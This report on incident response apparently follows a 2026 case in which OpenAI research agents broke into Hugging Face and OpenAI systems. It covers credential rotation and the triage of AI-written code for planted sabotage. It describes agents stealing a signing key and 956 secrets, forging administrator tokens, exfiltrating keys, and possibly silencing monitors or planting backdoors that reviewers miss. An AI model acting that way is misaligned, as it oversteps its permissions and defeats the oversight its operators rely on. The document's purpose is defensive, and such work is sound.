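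GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder case than Astra. Agents running on it took part in the attack on Hugging Face, yet OpenAI withdrew only the research model's family. OpenAI had some reason to treat them differently. The research model drove most of the attack and had no customers, and OpenAI found that production instructions and software could cut attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. These reasons support running GPT-5.6 Sol under controls, but they don't show that its weights are good. OpenAI gives no score for the research model on the test that measured this reduction, so outsiders cannot tell whether it behaved worse than GPT-5.6 Sol.

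A checkpoint counts as "known good" only if the laboratory can show that its file is unchanged, that its training did not reward the behaviour in question, that it did not learn from a suspect model's outputs, and that it behaves well in tests it has not trained on. Few checkpoints are likely to meet all four conditions after an incident like the one in July. OpenAI could go back to a checkpoint from before May, when it began training its new research models. But OpenAI deliberately trained agents to work together, and it believes that the improvised communication grew out of that training. A checkpoint that already had that training could have the same tendency, and an earlier one could acquire it if OpenAI repeated the training unchanged.

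## Credential rotation when keys may have been copied

If an agent copied passwords and keys from a server, whoever has the copies can still use them after the server is rebuilt. The credentials also keep working for their owners, so nothing appears to be missing. A copied credential stops working only when it expires or someone revokes it, which means making the server refuse it. Rotation means revoking a credential and issuing a replacement.

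Rotating only the credentials that an intruder has been seen using can leave other stolen keys active. In July, agents sometimes used a credential long after they had taken it. OpenAI's table of events shows that they extracted a key to Hugging Face's corporate VPN, its private network, at 20:18 on 11 July and enrolled a sandbox in that network at 22:59 the next day, almost 27 hours later. The sandbox belonged to a Modal customer, and the agents had broken into it on 9 July. They also found a private key for Hugging Face's code repositories on 11 July and flagged it for later use. A responder who searched the sign-in records at midnight that night could have missed both keys.

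Responders should rotate every credential the agents could have read. To find these, they need to list every secret accessible from each machine or account the agents controlled, including secrets in memory. They should also search the agents' transcripts, because any password an agent printed is now in its transcript and in every copy investigators made of it. A model later trained on the transcript could memorise the password too.

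### Four kinds of credential

| Kind | What it is | How long a copy works | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | A secret that a person or program presents to sign in | Until someone changes it | Change it and end all open sessions |
| Long-lived token | A string that a server issues to a program in place of a password | Often months or years | Revoke it at the server that issued it |
| Short-lived token | A similar string that expires within minutes or hours | Until it expires | Stop the intruder from getting the next one |
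| Signing key | A secret with which a server marks tokens as genuine | Until every server stops accepting its signatures | Replace it wherever servers create or check tokens |

Two-factor authentication protects the sign-in but often does not protect the session that follows. CircleCI, which builds and tests software for other companies, reports that malware on an engineer's laptop stole such a session in December 2022. The engineer had already passed the two-factor check, so the intruder could use the session to impersonate them from another location.

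Short-lived tokens limit the damage from a single theft, but an intruder who still controls the machine can fetch a new token when the old one expires. The script that agents ran on Hugging Face's machines began by uploading each machine's temporary cloud credentials, and the agents could have used it to fetch new ones.

A signing key is more dangerous than the other three because its holder can create new credentials. A signed token is a short text stating, for example, that the bearer is an administrator until six o'clock, with a signature computed from that text and the key. A server receiving it checks the signature and expiry time, but often doesn't check whether the token is on a list of those it has issued. Revoking individual accounts therefore doesn't lock out someone who has the key, because they can sign a token for another account.

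The two compromises of OpenAI's Artifactory server differed in whether the agents had the signing key. In June, without the key, they sent the server a forged administrator token with an invalid signature, and a flaw in the renewal process made it return a valid one. OpenAI could stop this by blocking the renewal route. On 13 July the agents stole the key and could produce valid signatures without going through the server. Within half an hour they had used a forged token to obtain a full inventory of the server's users, groups and permissions.

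### A signing key from 2016

In 2023, a hacking group called Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The US government set up the board to study major incidents. The group, which the board links to the Chinese government, took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

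The group Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts. A separate flaw made Microsoft's business email service accept those tokens too, so the group could use the key to access almost any Exchange Online account. The State Department noticed unusual access on 15 June 2023 and told Microsoft the next day. Microsoft first assumed that the group had compromised devices or stolen ordinary credentials, and discovered the forged tokens only on 26 June. If Microsoft had only reset the victims' passwords, the group could have continued to forge tokens.

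Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. But it replaced its consumer signing keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after the manual process contributed to a major cloud outage. It had no automatic alerts to staff about the age of active keys. Halting replacement avoided further outages of that kind but left a seven-year-old key valid.

The board says Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, two days before the date it gives for Microsoft's discovery of how the group was using the key, so one of the dates may be wrong. Microsoft also cleared cached data in other systems to invalidate credentials derived from the key. This step is easy to forget, but a system that has stored the result of an earlier check may keep admitting the intruder after the key is invalidated. Storm-0558 almost immediately began sending phishing emails to get back into the same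 mailboxes, which is good evidence that it had lost its access.

Microsoft pursued 46 hypotheses about the theft, but by the end of the Cyber Safety Review Board's review it still didn't know how or when the group had got the key. In September 2023 it publicly suggested that the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a file that records a computer's memory when the computer fails. It later told the board that it had found no crash dump containing the key. The board also considers it unresolved whether the group took other keys. Responders who don't know how one key was stolen can't tell which others could have been stolen the same way.

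### One key, two models

After the theft of 13 July at OpenAI, agents left an encrypted copy of the signing key in Artifactory's cache, which also held the material needed to decrypt it. On 19 July, agents in a separate run, on a different model, used that copy to become administrators again.

Those agents did not have to repeat the original attack or communicate with the agents that had carried it out. A laboratory could have ended every run from 13 July and still been exposed, because the means of getting in remained on the server. The agents had also sent the key to an outside site, so OpenAI could not assume that only its own agents had it.

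The key still worked on 19 July because OpenAI had not yet noticed the theft. Replacing keys on a schedule protects against thefts that nobody has noticed. If OpenAI had replaced the key every three days, the copy from 13 July would have stopped working by 16 July at the latest. Agents that could still run code inside Artifactory might have stolen the new key, but that would have taken another attack, which could have set off another alarm.

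The 956 secrets that agents read the same day came from OpenAI's secrets management service, a central store from which programs fetch passwords and keys. They included Artifactory's master key, which encrypts other stored secrets, and its join key, which lets another service join the group of services that trust one another. If responders replaced the signing key but kept the old master key, an agent that obtained the encrypted new signing key might be able to decrypt it.

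OpenAI reports closing two of the routes the agents had used to gain control, but does not say whether it replaced the signing key or the 956 secrets. Once OpenAI had removed Artifactory from the affected research environment, the signing key no longer gave access to anything there, but the removal did not protect any other system that one of the secrets could open.

### Alerts from a monitor whose credentials were stolen

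A sensor is a program that reports activity on a machine to a central monitoring system. OpenAI has not described the permissions attached to the sensor credentials among the 956 secrets, and what a thief could do with the credentials depends on those permissions. With few permissions, a thief might learn which machines have sensors and target the others. With more, the thief could send false reports that appear to come from a sensor, making a compromised machine look normal or raising false alarms elsewhere. With administrative permissions, the thief could switch sensors off.

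The alert that began the response came before the theft, so the theft does not cast doubt on it. Responders who have evicted an intruder usually watch their monitoring tool for signs of a return, but a lack of alerts after the theft proves little if the intruder could have silenced the tool.

Staff should still act on an alert, but investigators should confirm it from an independent source before including it in their account of events. A forged alert could send them to the wrong machine.

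Before responders can trust the monitor again, they need to issue every sensor a new credential from a machine the agents never controlled, reinstall sensors wherever agents had root access, and trigger a harmless test event on each machine. If the event doesn't appear in the central system, that sensor isn't working. Responders can check sensor records made between the theft and the test against the cloud provider's logs or network records.

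### The chance of missing one

Suppose staff replace all 956 secrets and have a 0.1% chance of overlooking each one, independently of the others. The chance that they overlook none is 0.999 multiplied by itself 956 times:

P(at least one missed) = 1 − 0.999⁹⁵⁶ ≈ 0.62

Careful staff would therefore have about a 62% chance of leaving at least one stolen secret working. To bring that chance below 5%, they would have to miss no more than about one secret in 18,600. Adding a second check is more practical. If a separate reviewer catches nine out of ten omissions, the chance falls to about 9%.

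Missing 0.1% of the credentials that need replacing is a realistic error rate. In *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas write that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, intended to replace every credential exposed when an intruder broke into Okta, which manages sign-ins for other businesses. Cloudflare overlooked one token and three service accounts (accounts that programs use) out of "thousands". If "thousands" means between 2,000 and 5,000, Cloudflare missed between 0.08% and 0.2%.

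On 14 November 2023, almost four weeks after the Okta breach of 18 October, an intruder began testing which systems the stolen credentials could access. The intruder failed to get into Okta or Cloudflare's customer dashboard. The next day, the intruder used the overlooked token to get through Cloudflare's gateway, then used one of the service accounts to enter the company's internal wiki and bug tracker. That account had administrator rights, which the intruder used to create another account that looked like an ordinary employee's. The intruder also read internal records about replacing secrets and Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach, which might have revealed what the company had overlooked.

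Cloudflare did not rotate the four credentials because staff wrongly believed they were unused. The arithmetic above assumes independent mistakes, but these four had a common cause. If mistakes tend to come in groups, a perfect rotation is more likely than the formula gives, but an imperfect one leaves more credentials working. A reviewer who shares the mistaken belief will miss the same credentials.

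Staff should revoke credentials they think are unused. This disrupts nothing unless a program still uses one, in which case the program fails and staff learn who was using the credential.

Staff can also check their work by listing the date each secret last changed. Any secret with a date before the rotation was missed. CircleCI added such dates for some of the secrets its customers store, so that customers could verify their own rotation. The check covers only listed secrets, so staff also have to search for passwords in source code, old documents and individual machines.

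### When to issue the replacements

If responders store a new secret where the intruder can still read it, the intruder gets the new secret too. On 19 July the agents had tokens for OpenAI's secrets management service. If staff had changed a database password at 15:00 and saved the new one in that service, an agent whose token still worked could have read it at 15:01. The staff's records would show that the password was changed after the theft at 14:43, so a reviewer looking for credentials that staff had failed to change would not flag it.

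CircleCI took this risk. It began replacing customers' GitHub tokens on 31 December 2022, after learning that an intruder had compromised one customer's token, but it did not shut off the affected engineer's access until 4 January. For four and a half days, new tokens could have gone into databases the intruder could still reach. CircleCI's last record of unauthorised activity in its production systems is from 22 December, so the intruder probably did not copy the new tokens. CircleCI took its later steps in a safer order, replacing all potentially exposed production machines by 22:30 on 4 January and revoking customers' project tokens about five hours later.

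Responders can avoid much of the problem by revoking a dangerous credential immediately and waiting to issue the replacement until they have a clean place to store it. The service that uses the credential will be down in the meantime, so the decision depends on whether the outage would do more harm than an intruder's continued access. For a package server in a research environment, the outage is usually the better choice.

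CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*, which the US cybersecurity agency issued after intruders hid malicious code in a widely used network management product, divides the work into preparation, eviction and a later check that eviction succeeded. Within such a plan, a laboratory should issue new credentials in this order:

1. **Remove the footholds.** These include the intruder's programs, accounts and scheduled tasks. At Cloudflare, responders disabled the stolen administrator account at 16:35 on 23 November, but the intruder had already installed remote-control software. The last known activity came 18 hours later, and responders removed the software about an hour after that.
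2. **Move to a clean machine.** An administrator who types a new password on a compromised laptop gives it away at once.
3. **Replace master keys, signing keys and the administrator credentials of identity systems.** Whoever holds these can create or read the credentials that come later in the list.
4. **Cancel and reissue what those systems had issued.** This covers tokens, open sessions and user passwords. A token signed with the old key may remain valid until every server rejects that key.
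5. **Replace the credentials of internal services.** Monitoring should come first, so that responders can watch the rest of the work, followed by build systems, cloud accounts and databases.
6. **Replace credentials for outside accounts.** The laboratory should warn the other companies much earlier, because they can revoke access on their side without waiting for it to finish.

### Why Windows networks need two resets

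Many Windows networks use Kerberos, which lets people sign in once and then reach many services. A server called a domain controller gives each user a ticket and protects it with a master key derived from the password of an account named krbtgt. *Active Directory Security Tip #8* explains that an intruder who learns this password or its hash can forge tickets, known as golden tickets.

Changing the KRBTGT password once does not stop the forgeries, because domain controllers accept both the current password and the previous one. CISA's *Reset Kerberos Ticket Granting Ticket (KRBTGT) Password Twice* (2025) therefore recommends a second reset at least ten hours after the first. Shaikh and Garg, two Microsoft engineers, trace which keys remain valid after each step. The table follows their account and adds a third reset and the case of an intruder who is still present after the first reset.

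| Stage | Keys the network accepts | Key stolen before the first reset | Key stolen between the first two resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reset | Old | Works | Does not exist yet |
| After the first | New 1 and old | Works | Works |
| After the second | New 2 and new 1 | Fails | Works |
| After the third | New 3 and new 2 | Fails | Fails |

An intruder who still controls a domain controller after the first reset can copy the new key, which stays valid after the second reset, so the intruder keeps access even though the team followed the instructions. Shaikh and Garg place the resets after responders have closed all back doors and warn that resets alone will probably not keep out an intruder who has succeeded before.

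The ten-hour wait between resets avoids disrupting legitimate users. According to Microsoft's *AD forest recovery reset the krbtgt password*, ten hours is the default maximum lifetime of a ticket, so by then users have replaced the tickets that depended on the old key. An earlier second reset invalidates tickets still in use, and every application may contact the domain controllers at once to get new ones. Some non-Windows clients may be unable to get a new ticket until the old one expires.

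But the stolen key also keeps working during the wait, and Shaikh and Garg acknowledge that the gap may not improve security. Ten hours is a long time to leave a master key with agents as fast as the ones in July. A laboratory that has seen forged tickets should probably make the second reset as soon as the first has reached every domain controller, and accept the disruption. It should also plan its backups around the resets, because staff can't restore a single domain controller afterwards from a copy that holds the old password.

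### Replacing everything or only some

Replacing every credential can take weeks. The UK's Ministry of Justice, which used CircleCI to deploy software on its cloud platform, found that teams had shared some service accounts between areas of the platform that were supposed to be separate. This made the exposure wider than it first thought, so it decided to replace every secret in use there. The Ministry's *Incident on 2023-01-05* (2023) reports that this took about four weeks. Staff started with the accounts that CircleCI had used directly, then replaced cloud keys in the same areas, then cloud keys everywhere else, and finally keys that they did not manage through code.

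After the November intrusion, Cloudflare replaced more than 5,000 production credentials in an emergency effort that occupied much of its technical staff until 5 January. CISA's *SolarWinds and AD/M365 Compromise Risk Decisions for Leaders* warned that evicting the SolarWinds intruders would require organisations to disconnect their networks from the internet for several days. Replacing OpenAI's 956 secrets would be a smaller job. At 15 minutes each, it would take 239 hours, or about six weeks for one person and one week for six people, not counting any outages.

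Selective rotation is quicker and lets staff concentrate on the most powerful credentials. It is reasonable if an independent source shows that the intruder could not have read the credentials left unchanged. Laboratories often lack such a source. A secrets store may log who read what, but an agent that takes a secret from a program's memory leaves no entry there. In the CircleCI breach, customer data was encrypted in storage, but the intruder extracted the encryption keys from a running process. CircleCI then told all its customers to replace all the secrets they had stored with it. It could not see whether anyone had used the stolen secrets on other companies' systems, and fewer than five customers had reported such use when it published its account.

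A laboratory in OpenAI's position should replace every credential the agents could have read, starting with the most powerful. It should also check what each one gives access to. If one of the 956 secrets opens a code repository, and a program there contains another password, the agents could have read that too. Prince and colleagues report that the intruder copied 76 of Cloudflare's code repositories onto a server the intruder controlled. Cloudflare couldn't confirm whether the copies had left its network, so it treated them as stolen and replaced the secrets inside, including the strongly encrypted ones.

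The most serious objection to rotating every credential is that it could cause outages, and Microsoft's experience shows that this concern has some basis. But a company that stops rotating keys after an outage will have less practice when it next has to rotate them. Laboratories can reduce the risk by rotating keys automatically and often in normal times, when a failure affects one service and the people who understand that service are available.

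Rotation can also destroy evidence. Deleting an old master key may leave investigators unable to decrypt the disks and databases they saved, and deleting an account may erase its history. Before rotating credentials, responders should export the record of when and from where each one was used. After making sure that no live system still accepts the old keys, they should keep those keys offline under separate control.

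Revoking a credential ends the chance to watch an intruder use it successfully, but a server can still record failed attempts. If staff keep a revoked token's identifier on a watch list, any later attempt to use the token can raise an alert. Some alerts will come from legitimate programs that nobody has updated. Once staff have fixed those programs, a further attempt suggests that someone still has a copy of the old token and is trying to get in.

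## Deciding which AI-written code to distrust

A laboratory that has rebuilt its machines and replaced its keys still runs its own code, most of which agents may have written. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, AI generates 75% of Google's new code, which developers then review, up from 25% in October 2024. Many other software companies have reported much lower shares. Fortune (2026) cites about 30% for Microsoft in April 2025.

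The safest response to a suspect model would be to undo every change it made during the suspect period. At a company like Anthropic, that would remove most of the recent work. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, so three months of changes contain about as many lines as two years of work at the older pace. Undoing changes also breaks later code that depends on them. If an agent added a function in May and fifty programs now call it, removing the function breaks all fifty.

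If a laboratory's agents have held tokens for its build system, as OpenAI's did, the laboratory has to decide which recent code changes it can keep. OpenAI does not report that its agents planted flaws in its code in July.

### Who wrote a change

Since the names on Git commits (recorded sets of changes) are only text, investigators need better evidence of who or what made each one.

| Record | What it can show | How it fails |
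|---|---|---|
| Commit signature | Someone used a particular key to sign exactly these files | An agent signs with an engineer's key |
| Agent identity, a separate account for each run | Which run made the change, and so which model and version | The agent uses a staff credential instead |
| Session record, the transcript of a coding session | The command that wrote each line | Nobody kept it, or someone edited the code afterwards |
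| SLSA provenance | Which build service made a program, and from which source code | The source code itself may contain the flaw |
| in-toto records | Approved parties carried out every step from source to release | An approved party may be the saboteur |

A commit signature covers the files, the message and the fingerprint of the previous commit, so changing any of these invalidates the signature. But an agent working on an engineer's computer often has all of the engineer's access. If that computer signs commits automatically, the agent's commits carry the engineer's valid signature. Some coding tools add a line naming the model to the commit message, but anyone can delete that line. It works better for the laboratory to give each agent run its own identity, with a short-lived credential and a record of the model version, the task and the person who started the run.

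SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of requirements for build services. At the first level, the service records what it built and how. At the second, it signs that record. At the third, the build steps cannot access the signing key, so an agent that controls one build cannot forge the record. With in-toto, the project owner signs a plan that lists the steps and the keys authorized to sign for each one. Whoever performs a step signs the hashes of its input and output files, and a checker confirms that the files from one step are unchanged when they enter the next.

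Programmers also rewrite commit history for innocent reasons. They squash several commits into one, or move them onto a newer version of the code (rebasing), and either can change the recorded names and dates. This confused people who investigated xz, a compression tool used across Linux systems, after a maintainer calling himself Jia Tan planted a backdoor in it in 2024. The analyst Alejandro Colomar noticed unusual time zones on some of Jia Tan's commits and suspected visits to an intelligence agency. Hess (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, replied that the project's other maintainer, Lasse Collin, had committed many of them, possibly after rebasing. Bachmeyer (2024), in the same discussion, quotes Colomar later admitting a mistake in his analysis of the dates. Collin also explained on the project's website, Tukaani, that the two maintainers had sometimes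 agreed to record a commit under the other's name.

When an engineer and an agent take turns editing a file, the record of who wrote what will be muddled. Even Anthropic, which measures how much of its code Claude writes, says that "our attribution pipeline has gaps". If investigators cannot establish who wrote a change, they should treat it as the suspect model's work.

### Sorting the changes

A laboratory can sort its recent code in six steps.

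1. **List every change in the suspect period.** Investigators should use the date when the code server received a change, taken from a copy of the server's log that the agents could not reach. The list should include build scripts, settings, test data and changes labelled as reversals. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, describe how attackers in 2021 added a backdoor to the programming language PHP, removed it, and then restored it by reverting the removal.
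2. **Identify the model and version.** Two versions of a model may have had different training and different access, so investigators may be able to clear one of them.
3. **Establish what the code controls.** A flaw in logging can hide all the others, and a flaw in access control can let an agent back in. Build and deployment code can spread a flaw to many machines. Training code can shape the next model, and evaluation code can conceal the result.
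4. **Find out who or what reviewed it.** A careful reading by someone who had no part in writing the change is worth much more than a quick approval or a review by the model that wrote it.
5. **Trace what depends on it.** If the logging program uses a small library for handling dates, that library needs the same treatment as the logging program.
6. **Choose whether to revert, rewrite, review or sample it.** Sampling means reading a random selection and leaving the rest in place.

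### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a change contains sabotage, L the loss if the sabotage stays in place, and c the cost of a review. A laboratory should review the change when:

p × L > c

If a review costs $150 and the loss would be $50 million, the review is worthwhile unless the probability of that loss is below 3 in a million. This assumes that reviewers find every flaw. If they find only a share d of flaws, the review is worthwhile when p × d × L > c, where p is the probability of the loss, L is its size and c is the cost of the review.

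Nobody has a good estimate of p. *Gram* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated runs, but its 17 scenarios gave the models incentives to sabotage, and overeagerness explained many of the cases. The rate in ordinary coding work is probably much lower.

Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 commits to sort and assumes that p is 1 in 10,000 for each. A review takes an hour, costs $150 and finds half of all flaws. Rewriting takes eight hours per commit, and the new code is one-tenth as likely to contain sabotage. These figures are invented.

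| Code | Commits | Loss from one flaw | p × L | Choice | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging, access and build | 200 | $50 million | $5,000 | Rewrite | 1,600 |
| Deployment, training and evaluation | 1,800 | $5 million | $500 | Review | 1,800 |
| Other code in use | 6,500 | $100,000 | $10 | Sample 300 | 300 |
| Abandoned experiments | 1,500 | $100,000 | $10 | Revert in bulk | 25 |

Leaving a commit in the first group alone has an expected cost of $5,000. Reviewing it costs $150 and leaves half the risk, for a total of $2,650. Rewriting it costs $1,200 and leaves a tenth of the risk, for a total of $1,700, so rewriting is cheapest. In the second group, the expected total is $500 for leaving a commit alone, $400 for reviewing it and $1,250 for rewriting it, so review is cheapest. In the third group, a $150 review would prevent an average loss of only $5.

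The whole plan takes 3,725 hours, or about six weeks for 20 people each working on it 30 hours a week. Counting both the work and the remaining risk, it costs about $1.2 million. Leaving everything alone would cost about $2 million, and reviewing all 10,000 commits would cost even more, about $2.5 million.

The plan doesn't require a precise value of p. If p were ten times higher or lower, the laboratory would still at least review the first group and only sample the third. But it would rewrite the second group at the higher value and leave it alone at the lower one.

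The weakest assumption is that p is the same everywhere. An agent that wants to keep its access has more reason to alter the sign-in code than to alter a script that draws charts. Sabotage is therefore more likely where the loss would be greater, which strengthens the case for spending most of the effort there. The formula also treats each flaw separately, but two small flaws may do serious damage together, for example if one opens a network connection and the other stops the monitor from recording it.

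### How often reviewers find planted flaws

The assumption that reviewers find half of all flaws may be too optimistic. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, tested 14 machine-learning practitioners, ten of them PhD students, on files that define the structure of an AI model. The researchers had added a backdoor that changed 1–1.5% of each file. The backdoor adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal state when a secret word appears in the input, and zero otherwise. The added numbers push the output towards whatever the attacker chose.

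Each participant received a clean and a backdoored file for each of two models and had 15 minutes to choose the better version. Eight of the 14 preferred the backdoored file for one model and ten preferred it for the other, and nobody raised a security concern. The researchers then warned them that a backdoor might be present and gave them five more minutes. One person found one of the two backdoors, which is one success in 28 attempts (about 4%). Several people flagged harmless code instead.

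The experiment was small and allowed little time. A team with thousands of changes to read might also be short of time. The task was easier than a real investigation in one respect, because the researchers had already picked out the right files.

In *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2024), five Python developers checked 20 programs whose main code looked correct but called a function containing a backdoor. They suspected none until they saw all the code. They then detected 65%, after an average of 15.4 minutes each. An automatic detector caught only 5%. A reviewer who reads the changed lines but not the functions they call could easily miss a backdoor in the same way.

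AI reviewers can read far more code than people can. Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they merge, and the company estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs were presumably accidental. Reviews might catch a smaller share of planted flaws, because a saboteur tries to make them look like ordinary code, though a reviewer told to look for sabotage might do better.

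How a laboratory combines a model's answers also matters. In one test, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) had a model judge five times whether a piece of code contained a backdoor and took the majority answer. If the answers vary independently, the majority will catch a flaw 94% of the time when the model detects it in 80% of attempts, but only 32% of the time when the model detects it in 40% of attempts. Investigating whenever any of the five answers raises an alarm would catch that subtler flaw 92% of the time. After suspected sabotage, a laboratory should probably investigate critical code if even one answer flags it, and accept more false alarms.

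People can still add to what an automated search finds. Anthropic reports that in an experiment on auditing whole models, its automated agent, working alone, identified one of three saboteur models. A person who read the most worrying transcripts supplied the evidence against the other two.

Another approach is to run the code and watch what it does. Kokkonis and colleagues built a tool called Lily that feeds a program automatically generated inputs for ten minutes and records the kinds of request the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. Lily raises an alarm if an input causes a combination of requests that is unusual for the new version and that the previous version doesn't make on the same input.

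In tests on 13 programs with planted backdoors, Lily caught the backdoor in 90% of 260 runs, 20 per program. On 432 harmless commits, it raised false alarms in 0.2% of runs. A laboratory that ran it once on each of 10,000 commits could therefore expect about 20 false alarms. Those runs would take about 1,700 machine-hours, which a hundred machines could finish in a day. Lily also shows reviewers where to look. For a backdoor that attackers once put into the file-transfer program vsFTPd, it narrowed 1,407 changed lines to seven.

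Lily can miss code that its inputs never reach. Across 337 changes to real projects, the inputs reached only about 32% of the relevant lines on average, mostly because the projects' test programs were immature. A backdoor can also require a cryptographic key that no random input will contain, as the xz backdoor did. Lily should also miss any flaw that makes no unusual request. The backdoor that Briglia and colleagues planted only adds numbers, and an altered scorer could mark a dangerous answer as safe without opening any extra files. Lily is therefore better suited to access and deployment code than to training and evaluation code.

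A laboratory that uses such a tool after an incident should take both the comparison version and the saved test inputs from before the suspect period. Kokkonis and colleagues found that an attacker who slips prepared inputs into the saved set can make Lily treat the backdoor's behaviour as normal more often.

### What a clean sample can establish

Suppose reviewers read 300 randomly chosen commits and find no flaw. If they catch every flaw, the 95% upper limit on the share of flawed commits is roughly 3/300, or 1%, by the same rule as for a model that passes every test. If they catch only half the flaws, the limit doubles to about 2%. At that limit, about 130 of the 6,500 commits in the example's third group could be flawed.

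If the reviewers did as badly as the participants in Briglia and colleagues' experiment, who found 1 in 28, the limit would be about 28%. A laboratory therefore needs to plant flaws and measure how many its reviewers catch before it can interpret a clean sample, just as it would test an AI analyst.

Sampling works well against widespread sabotage. If 2.5% of commits contained a flaw, the middle of the range in *Gram*, reviewers who caught half the flaws in the code they read would have a 98% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300 commits. Finding one should be enough to move the whole group from sampling to full review, starting with other changes from the same run.

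A random sample is nearly useless for finding a single well-placed flaw. One flaw in 10,000 commits is a rate of 0.01%, one hundredth of the 1% limit. A sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it, and reviewers who catch half the flaws they read would find it 1.5% of the time. Reading more doesn't help much until the sample covers most of the code. To show that fewer than 0.1% of the third group's commits contain a flaw, the same reviewers would have to read more than 4,000 of the 6,500. Sampling is reasonable for that group only because one flaw there would do limited damage, which assumes the laboratory sorted the code correctly.

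### The Minnesota re-review

In 2021, the maintainers of the Linux kernel had to sort through suspect code from the University of Minnesota. Researchers there had used false names in 2020 to submit deliberately faulty changes, to see whether reviewers would catch them. After more doubtful submissions from the university in April 2021, the maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman banned it from contributing. *Revertion of all of the umn.edu commits* (Cook, 2021) quotes his proposal to revert the university's earlier work and review it afterwards.

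Kroah-Hartman posted 190 reversals and listed 68 other changes that would not revert easily, according to LWN, a news site that covers Linux. Those 68 were 26% of the total, even though the university had contributed only a tiny share of the project's code. At a laboratory where one model wrote most of the recent changes, a larger share would probably be hard to revert.

Even the easy reversals needed review, because undoing many of the original changes would have brought back real bugs. According to a reader's comment under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), Kroah-Hartman dropped a reversal when reviewers judged the original change valid. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board had to re-review 435 commits. Tom's Hardware's *Linux 5.13 Release Candidate 3 Fixes 37 Patches From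 Banned University* reports that Kroah-Hartman reverted 37, or about 9% of that total, and added correct fixes in their place.

None of the 37 seems to have been sabotage. Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* quotes LWN's account of the five changes sent under false names. One was an ordinary fix sent from the wrong account, and another was meant to insert a bug but turned out to be valid code. The other three contained real bugs, and maintainers accepted none of them, though not always because they had noticed the bug. If the kernel's maintainers had kept the 190 reversals without further review, they would have lost many good fixes and removed no known sabotage.

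The re-review took more than 80 developers, who each checked about five commits. At that rate, 10,000 commits would need more than 1,800 developers. The re-review also missed some of the university's code. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) names a visiting student who had sent four changes from a Gmail address that was not on the board's list. A search by author would also miss commits that an agent made under an engineer's name.

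### What source review would have missed in xz

The saboteur in the xz case, Jia Tan, was one of the people responsible for review. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* dates Jia Tan's first direct merges into the project to 30 December 2022, after months of helpful work. The backdoor appeared more than a year later, in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. It weakened the sign-in checks of OpenSSH, a program administrators use to control machines remotely, and people discovered it because it slowed systems down.

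Two parts of the xz backdoor were in places a source reviewer would probably skip. Jia Tan hid the harmful code in compressed files that looked like test data. The instructions for extracting it were in a modified build file, build-to-host.m4, which was in the release package but not in the Git repository. The repository also contained a line that made Git ignore that file. In his later review, Collin judged the line correct, because the build tools normally generate the file afresh.

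Signatures did not help because Jia Tan both created and signed the two release packages, as Collin, writing as Larhzu, confirms in *xz backdoor*. An in-toto plan would probably have listed Jia Tan as an approved releaser, so his records would have passed too. The plan would have caught the change only if it had required a second party to build the package independently and compare the files.

Jia Tan also added a full stop at the start of a line in another build file. The build process checks whether a system supports Landlock, a security feature that limits what a program can do, and the full stop made that check fail. Collin committed a fix on 30 March 2024, and Velvindron (2024) pointed out the fix the next day in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*.

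Collin then reviewed the changes from December 2022 to March 2024 one by one. He found a few that served the backdoor, many ordinary mistakes, and a lot of acceptable work, most of which he kept.

This case suggests that a laboratory should build each program from the repository and compare the result with what it runs. It should also delete any binary test file unless someone can supply the program that generates it, and review a one-character change to a security check as carefully as a thousand new lines.

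Most of the suspect work in the Minnesota case was good, which supports reviewing code before reverting it. The xz case is a reason to be careful about what that review covers. Both lessons apply to a laboratory's own agents, because most of their changes are probably honest and useful, but they may have been trusted, as Jia Tan was, to write, review and release code.

### Rewriting critical code

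Rewriting code can remove a deliberately hidden flaw without anyone having to find it. This is a strong argument for rewriting the few small programs that everything else relies on, such as the one that collects logs, because people who knew to look for planted backdoors found between 4% and 65% of them. The new author should work from a description of what the program must do, or from a version older than the suspect period, because anyone who works from the suspect code may copy the flaw.

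The main objection to rewriting is that it can lose old fixes for problems nobody remembers. It can also introduce bugs, and an accidental bug in a sign-in check may be as dangerous as a planted one. Collin could keep most of Jia Tan's work because he had known the code for years, but few engineers know a program that well when an agent wrote it last month. The choice should therefore depend on the program's size and whether anyone understands it. Rewriting is usually better if the program is short and nobody understands it.

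Rewriting code also takes less human effort than it used to. Anthropic says writing code now takes almost no human time, while human review has become a bottleneck. If a model does the rewriting, someone still has to review the new code, so the laboratory gains only if it has better reason to trust the new code's author than the original author.

A model that shares training with the suspect model is a poor choice for rewriting or reviewing the suspect's code, because it may repeat the same flaw or miss it in review. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code and also reviews it. This automated review is useful against ordinary mistakes, but if one version of Claude came under suspicion, investigators should give little weight to approvals from that version or its close relatives.

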